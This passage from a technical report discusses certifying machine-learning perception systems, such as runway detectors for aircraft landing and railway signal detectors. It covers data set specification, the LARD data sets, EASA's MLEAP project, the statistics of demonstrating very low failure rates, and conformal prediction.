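Getting the models onto suitable on-board computers is also a problem. Confiance.ai studied how to choose hardware that meets limits on size, power, response time and cost, and found that the choice still depends mainly on experiments. The Cour des comptes judged that the national strategy had made real progress on trustworthy AI but had mixed results in embedded AI, partly because French component makers struggle to raise money and to stand out from foreign competitors.

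The white paper's open question about data affects almost all its other open questions. Engineers can use DEEL's tools to measure how often a detector misses the runway in a set of images, or how slight changes to those images affect its output. But these measurements are weak evidence about real flights unless the images represent the operational design domain, and in 2021 the group did not know how to prove that they do.

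## Specifying a learned function and the data behind it

As a software requirement, "find the runway" leaves almost everything unspecified. It works as an instruction to a pilot because a pilot already knows what a runway looks like. Delseny and colleagues show the difficulty with the word "pedestrian". A dictionary defines it as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Engineers who write "person" instead must then define a person, and each new definition replaces one everyday word with another without specifying what a computer should look for in the pixels.

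Requirements for conventional software also contain vague words, but programmers decide what they mean when they write the code, and a reviewer can read what they decided. For a learned component, the meaning depends on the training images. If none of them shows a runway under snow, the data leave open whether one counts as a runway. Delseny and colleagues therefore regard the data set as part of the specification and want it to meet the standards for written requirements, such as correctness, completeness and consistency.

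### The function, the domain and the data

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) wrote a specification for the runway camera in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (ODD stands for operational design domain.) The intended function is to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway during the approach. They divide this function into three stages, and their paper covers only the first. In the first stage, a network draws a box around the runway. The second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and the third uses conventional geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from the corners.

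The operational design domain states the conditions in which the function has to work, though the real world always contains others. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), designers describe the conditions that the whole product may meet, then assign each subsystem the portion in which it must work properly. An aircraft may therefore land in snow even if the camera's portion excludes snow, as long as something switches the camera off. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) builds a drone detector's domain from scenarios provided by experts, which cover the weather, moving objects such as drones and birds, fixed scenery, and details such as the sun's position.

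The data set has to represent both the function and the domain. Its labels show the correct answers, and its selection of images shows the conditions in which the network must give them. The written domain may include dusk even if the data set has no images taken at dusk, and checking either one alone would not reveal the gap.

Words can still do part of the job. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues sorted the things visible in an approach image by how much they should matter:

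- The runway's four-sided outline and main markings are essential.
- Tyre marks and the control tower may help, but the detector must manage without them.
- The colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference.
- Cars or a central barrier should rule a detection out, because they belong to a motorway.

Engineers can test a detector against each of these statements. But from several kilometres away the markings are too small to see, so a motorway has much the same visible features as a runway.

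### Complete or representative

A data set is complete if it covers the operational design domain by the developers' criteria. It is representative, in the usual statistical sense, if conditions occur in it in the same proportions as in service. A data set can easily have one property without the other.

If one approach in 100,000 combines a low sun with a wet runway, a random sample of 10,000 approaches is representative but has a 90% chance of containing no such approach. Developers could instead collect equal numbers of images for every condition. The data set would then be complete, but a detector's average score on it would be misleading. A detector that misses one runway in 1,000 in clear air and one in 10 in fog fails on about 5% of a test set that is half fog, but on only about 0.2% of real approaches if 1% of them are foggy. Developers can correct the average by weighting each condition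 by its frequency, if they know how common each condition is.

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues use a stricter definition from the draft aviation standard, under which a representative data set must also cover the full range of every parameter and match each parameter's specified distribution. This still leaves a gap because it considers each parameter separately. For example, a specification might require half the images to be taken at night and half in fog. A data set could meet both requirements with equal numbers of foggy night images and clear day images, but no images of clear nights or foggy days.

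The properties also matter differently in training and testing. In DEEL's guidelines on collecting data, *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2021) ask for realistic proportions in the test set but let developers over-represent difficult or critical situations in the training set. Delseny and colleagues could not agree on whether to require only the test set to be representative. They worried that developers would then lose one level of checking and discover weak training data late.

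Delseny and colleagues argue that nobody can show that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. With images, engineers can only detect some unrepresentative samples, by finding new images that differ from them. The paper contrasts this with a collection of nearly 90,000 mammograms, which all show the same part of the body and come from a carefully calibrated process. Delseny and colleagues see little hope of a comparable collection for cameras in the open without severe restrictions on the operational design domain.

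### Counting the situations in an approach

*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) restricts the runway camera to a "generic landing approach cone". The distance along the ground, the lateral angle from the centreline and the glide angle fix the aircraft's position relative to the aiming point, which is 300 metres beyond the start of the runway. Three more parameters fix its orientation. At the far end of the cone, 3 nautical miles out, the aircraft may be up to 390 metres to either side of the centreline and between about 210 and 370 metres above the runway.

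Engineers can check whether a data set covers the cone by dividing each parameter into bins and looking for an image in every combination of bins, or cell. The ranges below come from Ducoffe and colleagues, and the bin widths are illustrative. The weather and light levels come from a list that Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues made for recognising railway signals, but the list suits a runway camera equally well.

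| Parameter | Range | Bins | Cells so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, in steps of about 0.3 | 10 | 10 |
| Lateral angle | 4° left to 4° right, in steps of 1° | 8 | 80 |
| Glide angle | 2.2° to 3.8°, in steps of 0.2° | 8 | 640 |
| Yaw (heading relative to the runway) | 10° left to 10° right, in steps of 2° | 10 | 6,400 |
| Pitch | 8° nose-down to level, in steps of 2° | 4 | 25,600 |
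| Roll | 10° left to 10° right, in steps of 2° | 10 | 256,000 |
| Weather | Fog, heat haze, rain, snow and cloud, at three levels each | 243 | 62 million |
| Light | Sun's height (3 levels), sun's direction (3), brightness (2), light gradient (3) | 54 | 3.4 billion |

The number of cells is the product of the numbers of bins, so each added condition with three levels triples it. Halving the bin widths of the six geometric parameters multiplies it by 2⁶, or 64, to about 215 billion.

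Many of these cells are impossible, such as those that combine heavy snow with strong heat haze. But even if only one in 1,000 can occur, 3.4 million remain for a single runway, or 3.4 billion for 1,000 runways. Nobody will collect an image for every cell, so developers need a weaker criterion or fewer parameters.

A weaker criterion requires every pair of values to occur together in some image. If each weather and light condition counts as a separate parameter, no two parameters in the table have more than 100 combinations of values, so a few hundred well-chosen images might be enough. Such a data set could still miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions are present at once, such as a distant runway, light rain and the sun straight ahead. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues suggest looking for parameters that depend on each other, so that engineers can remove combinations that do not occur.

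### The LARD data set

LARD, short for Landing Approach Runway Detection, is DEEL's public collection of runway images. The first version has 14,433 synthetic training images of 32 runways at 16 airports. Ducoffe and colleagues made them with Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite imagery. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images from 40 other airports and 103 hand-labelled frames from real landing videos.

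Even if every training image fell in a different cell, the set would cover less than 6% of the 256,000 geometric cells in the table. The real coverage is lower because the team generated approaches by adding random variation around the middle of each range, which leaves few images near the edges of the cone.

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues checked this version against four requirements:

- **Completeness.** They plotted the aircraft positions, which spanned the whole cone, and mapped the airports, which were spread around the world.
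- **Representativeness.** They compared the training set with the test set and found similar distributions, though few images showed the runway from close up. They assumed that the test set was itself faithful to the domain. Since most of both sets came from one generator, the agreement shows consistency more than realism.
- **Accuracy of the labels.** The software calculates where the runway's corners appear in each synthetic image, which they accepted as precise enough.
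- **Suitability of the source.** They left the comparison between synthetic and real images to future work.

The domain also shrank as they worked. At first it covered any landing within the cone. They then excluded approaches where the aircraft was in the cones of two runways at once, because a detector cannot determine which runway the pilot intends to use. Finally, they limited it to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. This last limit came from the tool, although the requirement should be set first and a tool chosen to meet it. A later link to Microsoft Flight Simulator made the limit unnecessary.

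A system for clear daylight could still be useful. Ducoffe and colleagues note that aircraft can already land automatically in bad weather at suitably equipped airports, and that most accidents involving non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing in good weather.

### A second version, and the first results

Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) found in *LARD 2.0* that the original cone led to unrealistic landings. Their new cone narrows the lateral angle to 3° on each side but widens the glide angle to between 1.8° and 5.2°. It also ties the roll limit to distance, allowing the aircraft to bank by up to 30° when it is more than 4.5 kilometres out but by no more than 10° in the last 2.5 kilometres. This removes cells that no sensible approach would enter.

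The first version covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic. The second covers 260 of the world's busiest airports, with about 980 runways. Its images come from five sources: the virtual globes Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS, and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator. The team planned 30 images per runway from each source, almost 150,000 in all, but about 110,000 passed quality checks. They discarded images where the camera was inside a hillside, markings were missing, or the runway surface rippled. These losses probably affect mountainous and poorly photographed airports most, so the cleaning may have made the data less complete.

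Bougacha and colleagues also defined a margin outside the domain, where at least one parameter exceeds its normal range but stays within twice the limit. They trained one detector on runways inside the domain and another on runways in both the domain and the margin. The scores below are average precision, where 1 is perfect. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together.

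| Training targets | Score inside the domain | Score inside the domain and margin | Margin runways found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain only | 0.967 | 0.908 | 4,632 of 8,178 |
| Domain and margin | 0.870 | 0.967 | 7,808 of 8,178 |

The second detector scores lower inside the domain mostly because each runway it finds in the margin counts as a false alarm. Training slightly beyond the domain therefore seems worthwhile, since an aircraft near the boundary can easily drift across it. But the boxes are fairly loose. When the overlap must reach three quarters, each detector scores only about 0.81 on the runways it was trained to find. Average precision also doesn't measure the failure rate per approach.

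### Do synthetic images beg the question?

Developers want to know whether a detector will work in the real world, but a synthetic image contains only what the software's makers put into it. If the training and test images omit the same things, a good test score will not reveal the omissions. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that Google does not disclose how it combines and adapts its satellite images and that the process may introduce biases.

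Bougacha and colleagues' results support the objection. They trained a separate detector on images from each of the five sources and tested each detector on all five. The one trained on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four, so it had learned features specific to the simulator rather than features of runways in general. A developer who trained and tested only on X-Plane images would not have noticed this.

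One response is to train on images from several sources, which makes a detector less likely to rely on the quirks of one program. The detector trained on all five sources did best on average, and leaving out any one of them lowered the average score. Using several sources does not help with anything that all five leave out, such as perhaps raindrops on the lens. The test images in this experiment were also synthetic.

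In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) found that standard detectors could be accurate when trained on images from a commercial flight simulator and a few labelled real ones. For night-time images, which their real data lacked, they reported a benefit from adapting the detector to the difference between synthetic and real images. This suggests that a simulator can supply a condition missing from the real data.

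It is best to use synthetic images only for training and real ones for the final test. It doesn't matter which images a detector learned from if it then finds runways in independent images from real flights. Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues recommend validating the system on data from the equipment it will use in service. LARD's 103 real frames fall well short of this, because most come from cameras in the cockpit rather than on the nose, which shifts the runway towards the bottom right of the picture. There are also too few of them. By the formula in the DEEL guidelines, a perfect score on 103 independent images would show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 6%. Durand and colleagues' example allowed one failure in 10,000 approaches.

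### What MLEAP found

EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project to find methods that applicants could use to show that their data are complete and representative and that their models generalise and are robust. The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with a budget of €1,457,400, according to EASA's fact sheet *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*. The contractors were Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus; LNE, France's national testing laboratory; and Numalis, a software company specialising in AI reliability.

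Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in the executive summary of EASA's *MLEAP final report* (2024), describe three test problems:

- Transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong.
- Spotting dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%.
- Reproducing the tables of advice in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

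For data, the team reviewed more than 80 publications and tools and tried the most promising on small practice datasets before moving to the aviation problems. Some methods measured how varied the images were. Others compressed the data into a few dimensions to show how the samples were spread, looked for combinations of values that the data hardly covered, or recorded which parts of a network the data activated.

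Most of these methods gave useful hints about tables and images, but none measured completeness or representativeness directly. Galibert and colleagues list more than fifteen factors that influence the two properties, and no tool could isolate even a few of them. The results were "fuzzy", and experts had to interpret them. The analysis produced nothing helpful for speech. An applicant can use such methods to find gaps in a data set, but cannot cite a good result as proof that the data set has none.

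The team assessed generalisation by calculating limits on how much worse a model might do on new data. These limits were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for the deep networks that camera systems normally use. Most of the robustness properties it could verify held only near particular inputs, and the team recommended combining statistical tests, formal proofs and expert trials. It also questioned what a target such as 95% accuracy means until someone has examined the 5% the model gets wrong. If most of the missed damage were deep dents, the inspection system might be useless despite meeting its target.

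The project combined its advice into a six-step development process. Developers return to the data if the trained model misses its objectives, and check again once the model is running in its target environment. EASA (2024) said the findings would support its rulemaking and its work on the industry standard, but they are the contractors' opinions and do not commit the agency.

### Wrong labels and rare conditions

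Wrong labels harm both training, where the network learns from them, and testing, where testers judge the network by them. People who label many similar images in a row start to expect the same answer. Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues therefore recommend giving images to annotators in random order, recording who labelled each one, and having experts check a sample. They note that teams with large data sets often check only the images on which the model does worst. This saves work but would miss any labelling error that the model has learned to reproduce.

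Automatic labelling avoids errors from annotator fatigue but can repeat one mistake thousands of times. The public database behind LARD's second version often places runway corners several metres from their true positions, and the offset differs between image sources. To correct this, Bougacha and colleagues took a picture from directly above each end of every runway, labelled the striped markings in 500 of these pictures by hand, and trained a network to find them in the rest. Most of the data set's labels therefore depend on another learned component. If that network consistently placed a type of marking slightly too far forward, the error would appear in both the training and the test labels. The test score would not reveal it, but an independent survey of some of the runways would.

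A network needs many examples of a rare condition to learn it, so developers have to include more of them than would occur in service. MLEAP concluded that some trade-off between coverage and representativeness is unavoidable. Giving rare cases more weight does not always help. The project tried two ways of compensating for unbalanced data in ACAS Xu, and neither clearly improved generalisation. For testing, Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues suggest using one set in realistic proportions to estimate performance in service, with additional tests for the difficult cases.

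LARD still lacks most of those difficult cases. Bougacha and colleagues limited the second version to good weather so that they could compare all five sources, and they plan to use the flight simulators to add cloud, night and different seasons. The manufacturer can exclude a condition from the operational design domain until a data set covers it, but the aircraft then needs a reliable way to recognise that condition in flight and stop using the camera.

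## Failure rates, generalisation and prediction sets

Suppose the runway detector finds the runway in 99.99% of its test images, and the images represent its operational design domain. The safety assessment still requires a probability of failure per flight hour or per approach, but the test score is a success rate per image. Delseny and colleagues call this problem probabilistic assessment, and it involves three quantities that are easy to confuse.

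### Per hour, per image, or a score

A hardware failure rate is a number of failures per hour, which engineers estimate from many similar parts.

A model's error rate is a number of errors per input, and chance enters only through the images that a flight happens to produce. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), describe ordinary programs in the same way. If a program fails on each input with probability *p*, independently of the others, and receives *K* inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is

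1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*Kpt*)

A camera that takes 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a detector that is right on 99.99% of them would make about 3.6 errors an hour. Butler and Finelli start from a typical aviation target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. To meet it at 10 inputs a second, a program can fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵.

The third quantity is the confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that a detector computes for each box it draws. Training raises the score for correct boxes and lowers it for wrong ones, but this does not guarantee that boxes with a score of 0.99 are right 99 times in 100. A safety engineer who enters 0.01 in a fault tree based on that score is using a failure probability that nobody has measured.

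### How long a failure-free test must be

A system that fails with probability *p* per trial passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, testers need so many trials that a system with rate *p* would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The last step uses the approximations ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7/*p*.

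For rates per hour, the same rule gives the number of hours. The last column is based on an assumed test fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the test fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

Showing that the runway camera meets Durand and colleagues' target of one missed runway in 10,000 approaches requires 30,000 approaches without a miss, or about 47,000 with one. Collecting that many is expensive but possible, especially if airliners record the images during normal flights. For LARD's 103 real frames, the rule gives a limit of about 3%, compared with 6% from the more cautious formula in the DEEL guidelines.

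Real flight tests are usually much smaller. Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops autonomous flight systems, tested a camera-based landing system in Florida in March 2021 with FAA researchers present. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system temporarily lost its guidance function on two of 18 approaches. If these were 18 independent trials in ordinary conditions, they would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of such losses is below about 31%. Some of the approaches were deliberate attempts to stress the system, so the results don't justify even that bound for ordinary conditions.

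Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They argue that an observer with no prior opinion about a program, who has seen it run for *t*₀ hours without failure, should give it a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of surviving a further *t* hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000 and only a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. For an even chance of surviving a further billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failure.

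Both papers are about conventional software, but their arithmetic treats the program as a black box, so it applies unchanged to a learned component and to claims based on the miles that automated cars have driven.

### Attempts to shorten the test

Developers fix the faults that testing reveals, so one could measure how quickly a program improves and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six fixes. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

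A manufacturer could also cite its record with earlier products. If a development method has produced *n* sufficiently reliable systems out of *n*, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no prior opinion should assign a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to the next one also being reliable enough. After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next system will not be. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, but a company's first runway detector differs from its earlier flight software.

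Simulation looks more promising for a network than for most flight software, because running a network on stored images takes little computing time. Three billion hours at 10 images a second come to about 10¹⁴ images, which ten thousand processors, each handling 1,000 images a second, would get through in four months. The later article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) accepts that fast computers have made very long tests feasible, but argues that the test itself is then open to doubt, for instance over whether the program that marks the answers is right. For a camera, the larger doubt is whether 10¹⁴ simulated images contain the rare sights that would fool the detector in flight.

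The 2011 article also describes how engineers had reacted to the original argument. Some rejected probabilities for design faults and wanted better development practices instead. Others used the argument to defend the aviation software standard, saying that if nobody can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹, the authorities are right not to ask for it. Littlewood and Strigini think both groups still need probabilities, because calling one set of practices better than another means claiming that the resulting systems will fail less often. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 but recognises that very high reliability is extremely difficult to demonstrate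 by such testing.

Littlewood and Strigini's best suggestion is to treat good development practice as evidence that a program may contain no faults. If a program has a 99% chance of being free of faults, there is a 99% chance that it will never fail, however long the fleet flies. This is a sensible justification for the existing standards, at least for small and carefully written programs. It does not apply to the runway detector, because nobody expects a detector to be correct on every image in its domain, and its developers have usually measured an error rate above zero before they apply for approval.

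### Video frames are not separate trials

Flying 30,000 approaches would be expensive, but collecting 30,000 images takes only 25 approaches, since a two-minute approach filmed at 10 frames a second yields 1,200. But all the frames from one approach show the same runway in the same weather, through the same lens, with the sun in almost the same place. If the detector tends to succeed or fail for a whole approach at a time, the test consists of 25 trials. Even with no failures, the test would show only that the failure rate is below about 11% per approach.

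The truth usually lies somewhere in between. If each approach contributes *m* frames, and the errors in any two of them have correlation *ρ*, then *n* frames are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent frames for estimating an average error rate. With *m* = 1,200 and a correlation of only 0.05, the 30,000 frames are worth about 490.

Wrongly assuming independence does even more damage when engineers use that assumption to predict how the system will behave. Suppose a detector misses the runway in 1% of frames, and the landing system loses track of it after ten misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If they occur together because a low sun affects every frame of an approach, the probability is close to 1%, which is 18 orders of magnitude higher.

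Balduzzi and colleagues include consecutive misses by the network in their fault tree for loss of landing guidance. They also measure the autocorrelation time of the network's errors, which indicates how long an error tends to persist across frames and helps engineers design the filter that smooths the network's output. To estimate a failure rate per approach, it is safer to count each approach as one trial and to spread the approaches over many runways and days.

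### From a test score to a generalisation bound

A perfect score is a special case. Usually a detector makes some errors on the test set, and engineers need to know how much worse it could do on new images. A generalisation bound answers this question with a formula. Let *R* be the frozen detector's true error rate across its operational design domain, with each condition counted as often as it occurs, and let *R̂* be the error rate on *n* independent test images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives

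*R* ≤ *R̂* + √( ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*) )

with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, *δ* is 0.05 and the margin is √(3.0/20,000), or about 0.012. A detector with 2% errors on the test set therefore has a true error rate of at most 3.2%.

The formula applies to any network and any images, provided the images are sampled independently from the right distribution. However, it is loose when errors are rare. With no errors in 10,000 images, it gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate, whereas the rule of 3/*p* gives 0.03%. They differ because Hoeffding's margin is wide enough to cover error rates near 50%, where the measured rate varies most by chance. Shrinking the margin to one in 10,000 would take about 150 million images.

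Developers must also finalise the detector before anyone looks at the test set. If they try 100 detectors on the same 10,000 images and keep the best, the bound has to hold for all 100 at once. Dividing *δ* by 100 achieves this, but widens the margin from 1.2 to 1.9 points. This correction is valid only if they chose all 100 in advance. If they base each new version on the last test result, it is harder to calculate how much the bound weakens. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), warns that developers must carefully control repeated evaluations on a test set to keep the guarantees valid.

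It would be cheaper to get a guarantee from the training images, which are more numerous. But training selects one network out of all those it could have produced precisely because that network does well on those images. The classical solution is to make the bound hold for every candidate. If there are *H* candidates, the margin becomes

√( (ln *H* + ln(1/*δ*)) / (2*n*) )

A small network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln *H* is about 22 million. With 10,000 training images, the margin is about 33. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, this bound gives no information about the network's error rate. Getting the margin back to 1.2 points would take about 74 billion images.

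The bound is so poor because it also covers settings that memorise the training labels and fail on everything else. Trained networks usually do far better, and mathematicians have developed bounds that take more account of which networks training finds. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) still considers such bounds often too loose for industrial use, and MLEAP found them inconclusive for deep networks. For now, a developer who needs a figure for the failure rate has to get it from test images the network has never seen.

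EASA began to build rules around this idea in its first joint report with Daedalean, published in 2020 as *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. According to Cima and colleagues, that report examined how neural networks generalise and proposed a development process with a separate step for checking the trained model. In this step, developers evaluate a single model on the test set, derive guarantees on its performance, and pass these and the known failure cases to the safety assessment. Later steps check that the guarantees still hold on the aircraft's computer and that the data met the requirements. The process also relies on an in-flight monitor to detect images from outside the operational design domain.

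The data can also have gaps well inside the domain. For their landing system, Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 cells and found training or validation data in about 700. Most of the empty cells represented approaches too dangerous to fly just to collect images.

### Checking a confidence score

Averages over a test set do not distinguish easy images from hard ones. A landing system would benefit from a measure of how reliable the detector is on each image. Confidence scores could provide this measure if they were calibrated, meaning that boxes scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and likewise for every other score. Developers can check calibration by grouping test images by score and comparing each group's score with its success rate.

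Balduzzi and colleagues ran an equivalent check on a network that outputs six numbers describing the runway's shape and position in the image. For each number, the network also estimates how large its error is likely to be. The team divided the actual errors by these estimates, and the results roughly followed the standard bell curve, as they should if the estimates are right. The team then combined several networks trained from different starting weights, so that disagreement between them would add to the estimated uncertainty. The combined estimate was too large, which is safer than being too small.

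On the validation images, the errors were not centred on zero, mainly because of runways that were not in the training data. The bell curve also fitted the errors worst at the extremes. An airworthiness target of 10⁻⁷ depends entirely on those extremes, so a curve that fits 99% of the errors could still misestimate the probability of an extreme error by a large factor.

### Conformal prediction with 1,000 examples

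In conformal prediction, developers measure a trained network's errors on new examples and enlarge its later predictions accordingly. This does not rely on the network's own estimate of its uncertainty. The enlarged prediction, called a prediction set, is a bigger box for a detector and a list of possible labels for a classifier.

Suppose a camera on a train looks for signals beside the track, and the railway wants each box to contain the whole signal at least 90% of the time:

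1. Freeze the detector and collect 1,000 labelled signals that played no part in its training.
2. For each signal, measure how far the true box sticks out of the predicted box on the worst of its four sides, in pixels. The result is zero or negative if the predicted box already contains the whole signal.
3. Sort the 1,000 results from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply 1,001 by 0.9 and round up, which gives 901. Read off the 901st result, which might be 12 pixels.
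5. In service, extend every predicted box by 12 pixels on all sides.

The proof starts by adding a new signal's result to the sorted list. If nothing distinguishes the new signal from the calibration signals, its result is equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 positions. It is no greater than 12 pixels if it lands in one of the first 901, so the enlarged box contains the signal with a probability of at least 901/1,001, or just over 90%. The proof does not depend on how the detector works or how good it is, although a worse detector gets a larger margin.

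The guarantee is an average over both the calibration examples that developers might have drawn and the conditions in which the system operates. With a particular set of 1,000 examples, the true coverage would usually lie between 88% and 92%. A camera that covers 95% of signals in clear air and 45% in fog reaches 90% overall if a tenth of the signals are in fog, so a driver in fog cannot rely on the 90% figure. Developers can calibrate each condition separately, but they then need 1,000 examples of each.

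Conformal risk control generalises the method to cases where partial coverage is good enough. It replaces the yes-or-no question with any loss between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the box grows, such as the share of the signal left outside. Developers choose the smallest margin for which the losses on the 1,000 images, plus 1 for an imaginary image on which the method fails completely, total no more than 1,001 times the target. For a target of 10%, the 1,000 real losses may therefore total at most 99.1.

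### Experiments on railway signals

On high-speed lines, signals appear on a display in the cab, but equipping every secondary line with this system would cost too much. On those lines, a camera that reads trackside signals could help the driver. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), Andéol, Fel and colleagues from SNCF, Thales and the Toulouse institutes tested conformal prediction on the first stage of such a camera system, which finds the signals in the image.

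One study of railway signal detection used 1,395 images from cab videos of 25 French lines, with every visible signal marked by hand. It compared several existing detectors on 300 of the images, calibrated the best one on 700 and tested it on the remaining 395. Before calibration, 10.6% of the detected signals lay entirely inside their boxes, against a target of 90%. Adding a fixed number of pixels to each side raised the figure to 92.1%, and adding a fixed proportion of the box's width or height raised it to 89.4%. The 89.4% result is consistent with the guarantee, which holds on average over many repetitions. With proportional margins, the boxes grew to 2.26 times their original area.

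That is a good result for a method that needs so little computation, but it covers only the signals that the detector found. A second experiment, in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), used 3,414 images from 41 lines and also counted the missed signals. The team tested three detectors as supplied. They also fine-tuned two of them on 1,414 of the images, then calibrated them on 1,000 and tested them on the remaining 1,000.

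For detected signals alone, coverage was 92% to 100% against the same 90% target, and the sides of the boxes grew by an average factor of 1.3 to 2. The team also tried three requirements, of decreasing strictness, that counted missed signals as well. The table shows how much the sides had to grow with fixed pixel margins. A factor of 2 roughly quadruples a box's area.

| Detector | At least 75% of an image's signals covered, in 90% of images | 90% of signals covered on average | 90% of signal area covered on average |
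|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDet, as supplied | 9.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| DETR, fine-tuned | 7.7 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| YOLOv5m, fine-tuned | 26 | 13 | 12 |
| DETR and YOLOv5m, as supplied | Unattainable | Unattainable | Unattainable |

YOLOv5m needed the smallest margins when only detected signals counted, because its boxes were few but accurate. An assessor who saw only those figures would have picked it, but it was the worst of the three usable detectors once missed signals counted, because its few boxes had to stretch across the image to reach them. The two detectors in the last row left so many images without any box that no margin could meet the target.

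The strictest requirement produced boxes that Andéol and colleagues consider unusable in practice. None of the requirements penalised false alarms, so a box around the whole image would have scored perfectly. The images may also make the detectors seem better than they are. The team selected video frames by running an existing detector at a low threshold, so signals it missed are probably under-represented.

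Andéol and colleagues' 2025 paper covers more of the detector's task. A detector first discards boxes with low confidence, then reports the position and type of each remaining object. They choose the confidence threshold first, then calibrate a margin for the boxes and a set of possible labels for each object. The order matters because the threshold determines which boxes are left to enlarge. Their method controls the errors from all these steps with a single calibration set, and it works with almost any detector. If the label set for a signal contains both "stop" and "proceed", the train can slow down, which is safer than acting on the more likely label.

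### New conditions and very low error rates

The proof of the conformal guarantee relies on the new signal being equally likely to land anywhere in the list. This holds if the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable, but images from a summer calibration and a winter journey are not, because bare trees and low sun could make the winter errors systematically larger. A margin of 12 pixels might then cover far fewer than 90% of signals, and the calculation would show no sign of this.

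Only the calibration data have to match service conditions, so a railway can take a detector that somebody else trained on street scenes and calibrate it on its own lines. But the calibration data have to be as varied as those conditions. Daedalean's network made biased errors on runways it had not seen, so a margin calibrated only on familiar runways would probably be too small for new ones.

The problem also arises with video, because consecutive frames resemble each other more than they resemble the calibration images. Andéol and colleagues kept their frames at least three seconds apart in the first experiment and at least five in the second. This spacing limits the correlation between frames in the test, but a train in service receives every frame. The researchers expect long-term use to need guarantees adapted to continuous data streams.

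Even if exchangeability holds, guaranteeing a low error rate takes a great deal of data. For an error level *α*, the method ranks the *n* calibration errors from smallest to largest and sets the margin to the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. With 1,000 examples and a target of 1%, this is the 991st error. With a target of one in 1,000, it is the 1,000th, which is the largest in the calibration set. If *α* is smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), the position exceeds *n*, and only a box of unlimited size satisfies the guarantee. The 2025 paper's statement of the underlying theorem also includes this limit on *α*. An error level of one in a billion therefore needs at least 999,999,999 calibration examples, and that level applies per image, whereas the aviation target is per hour.

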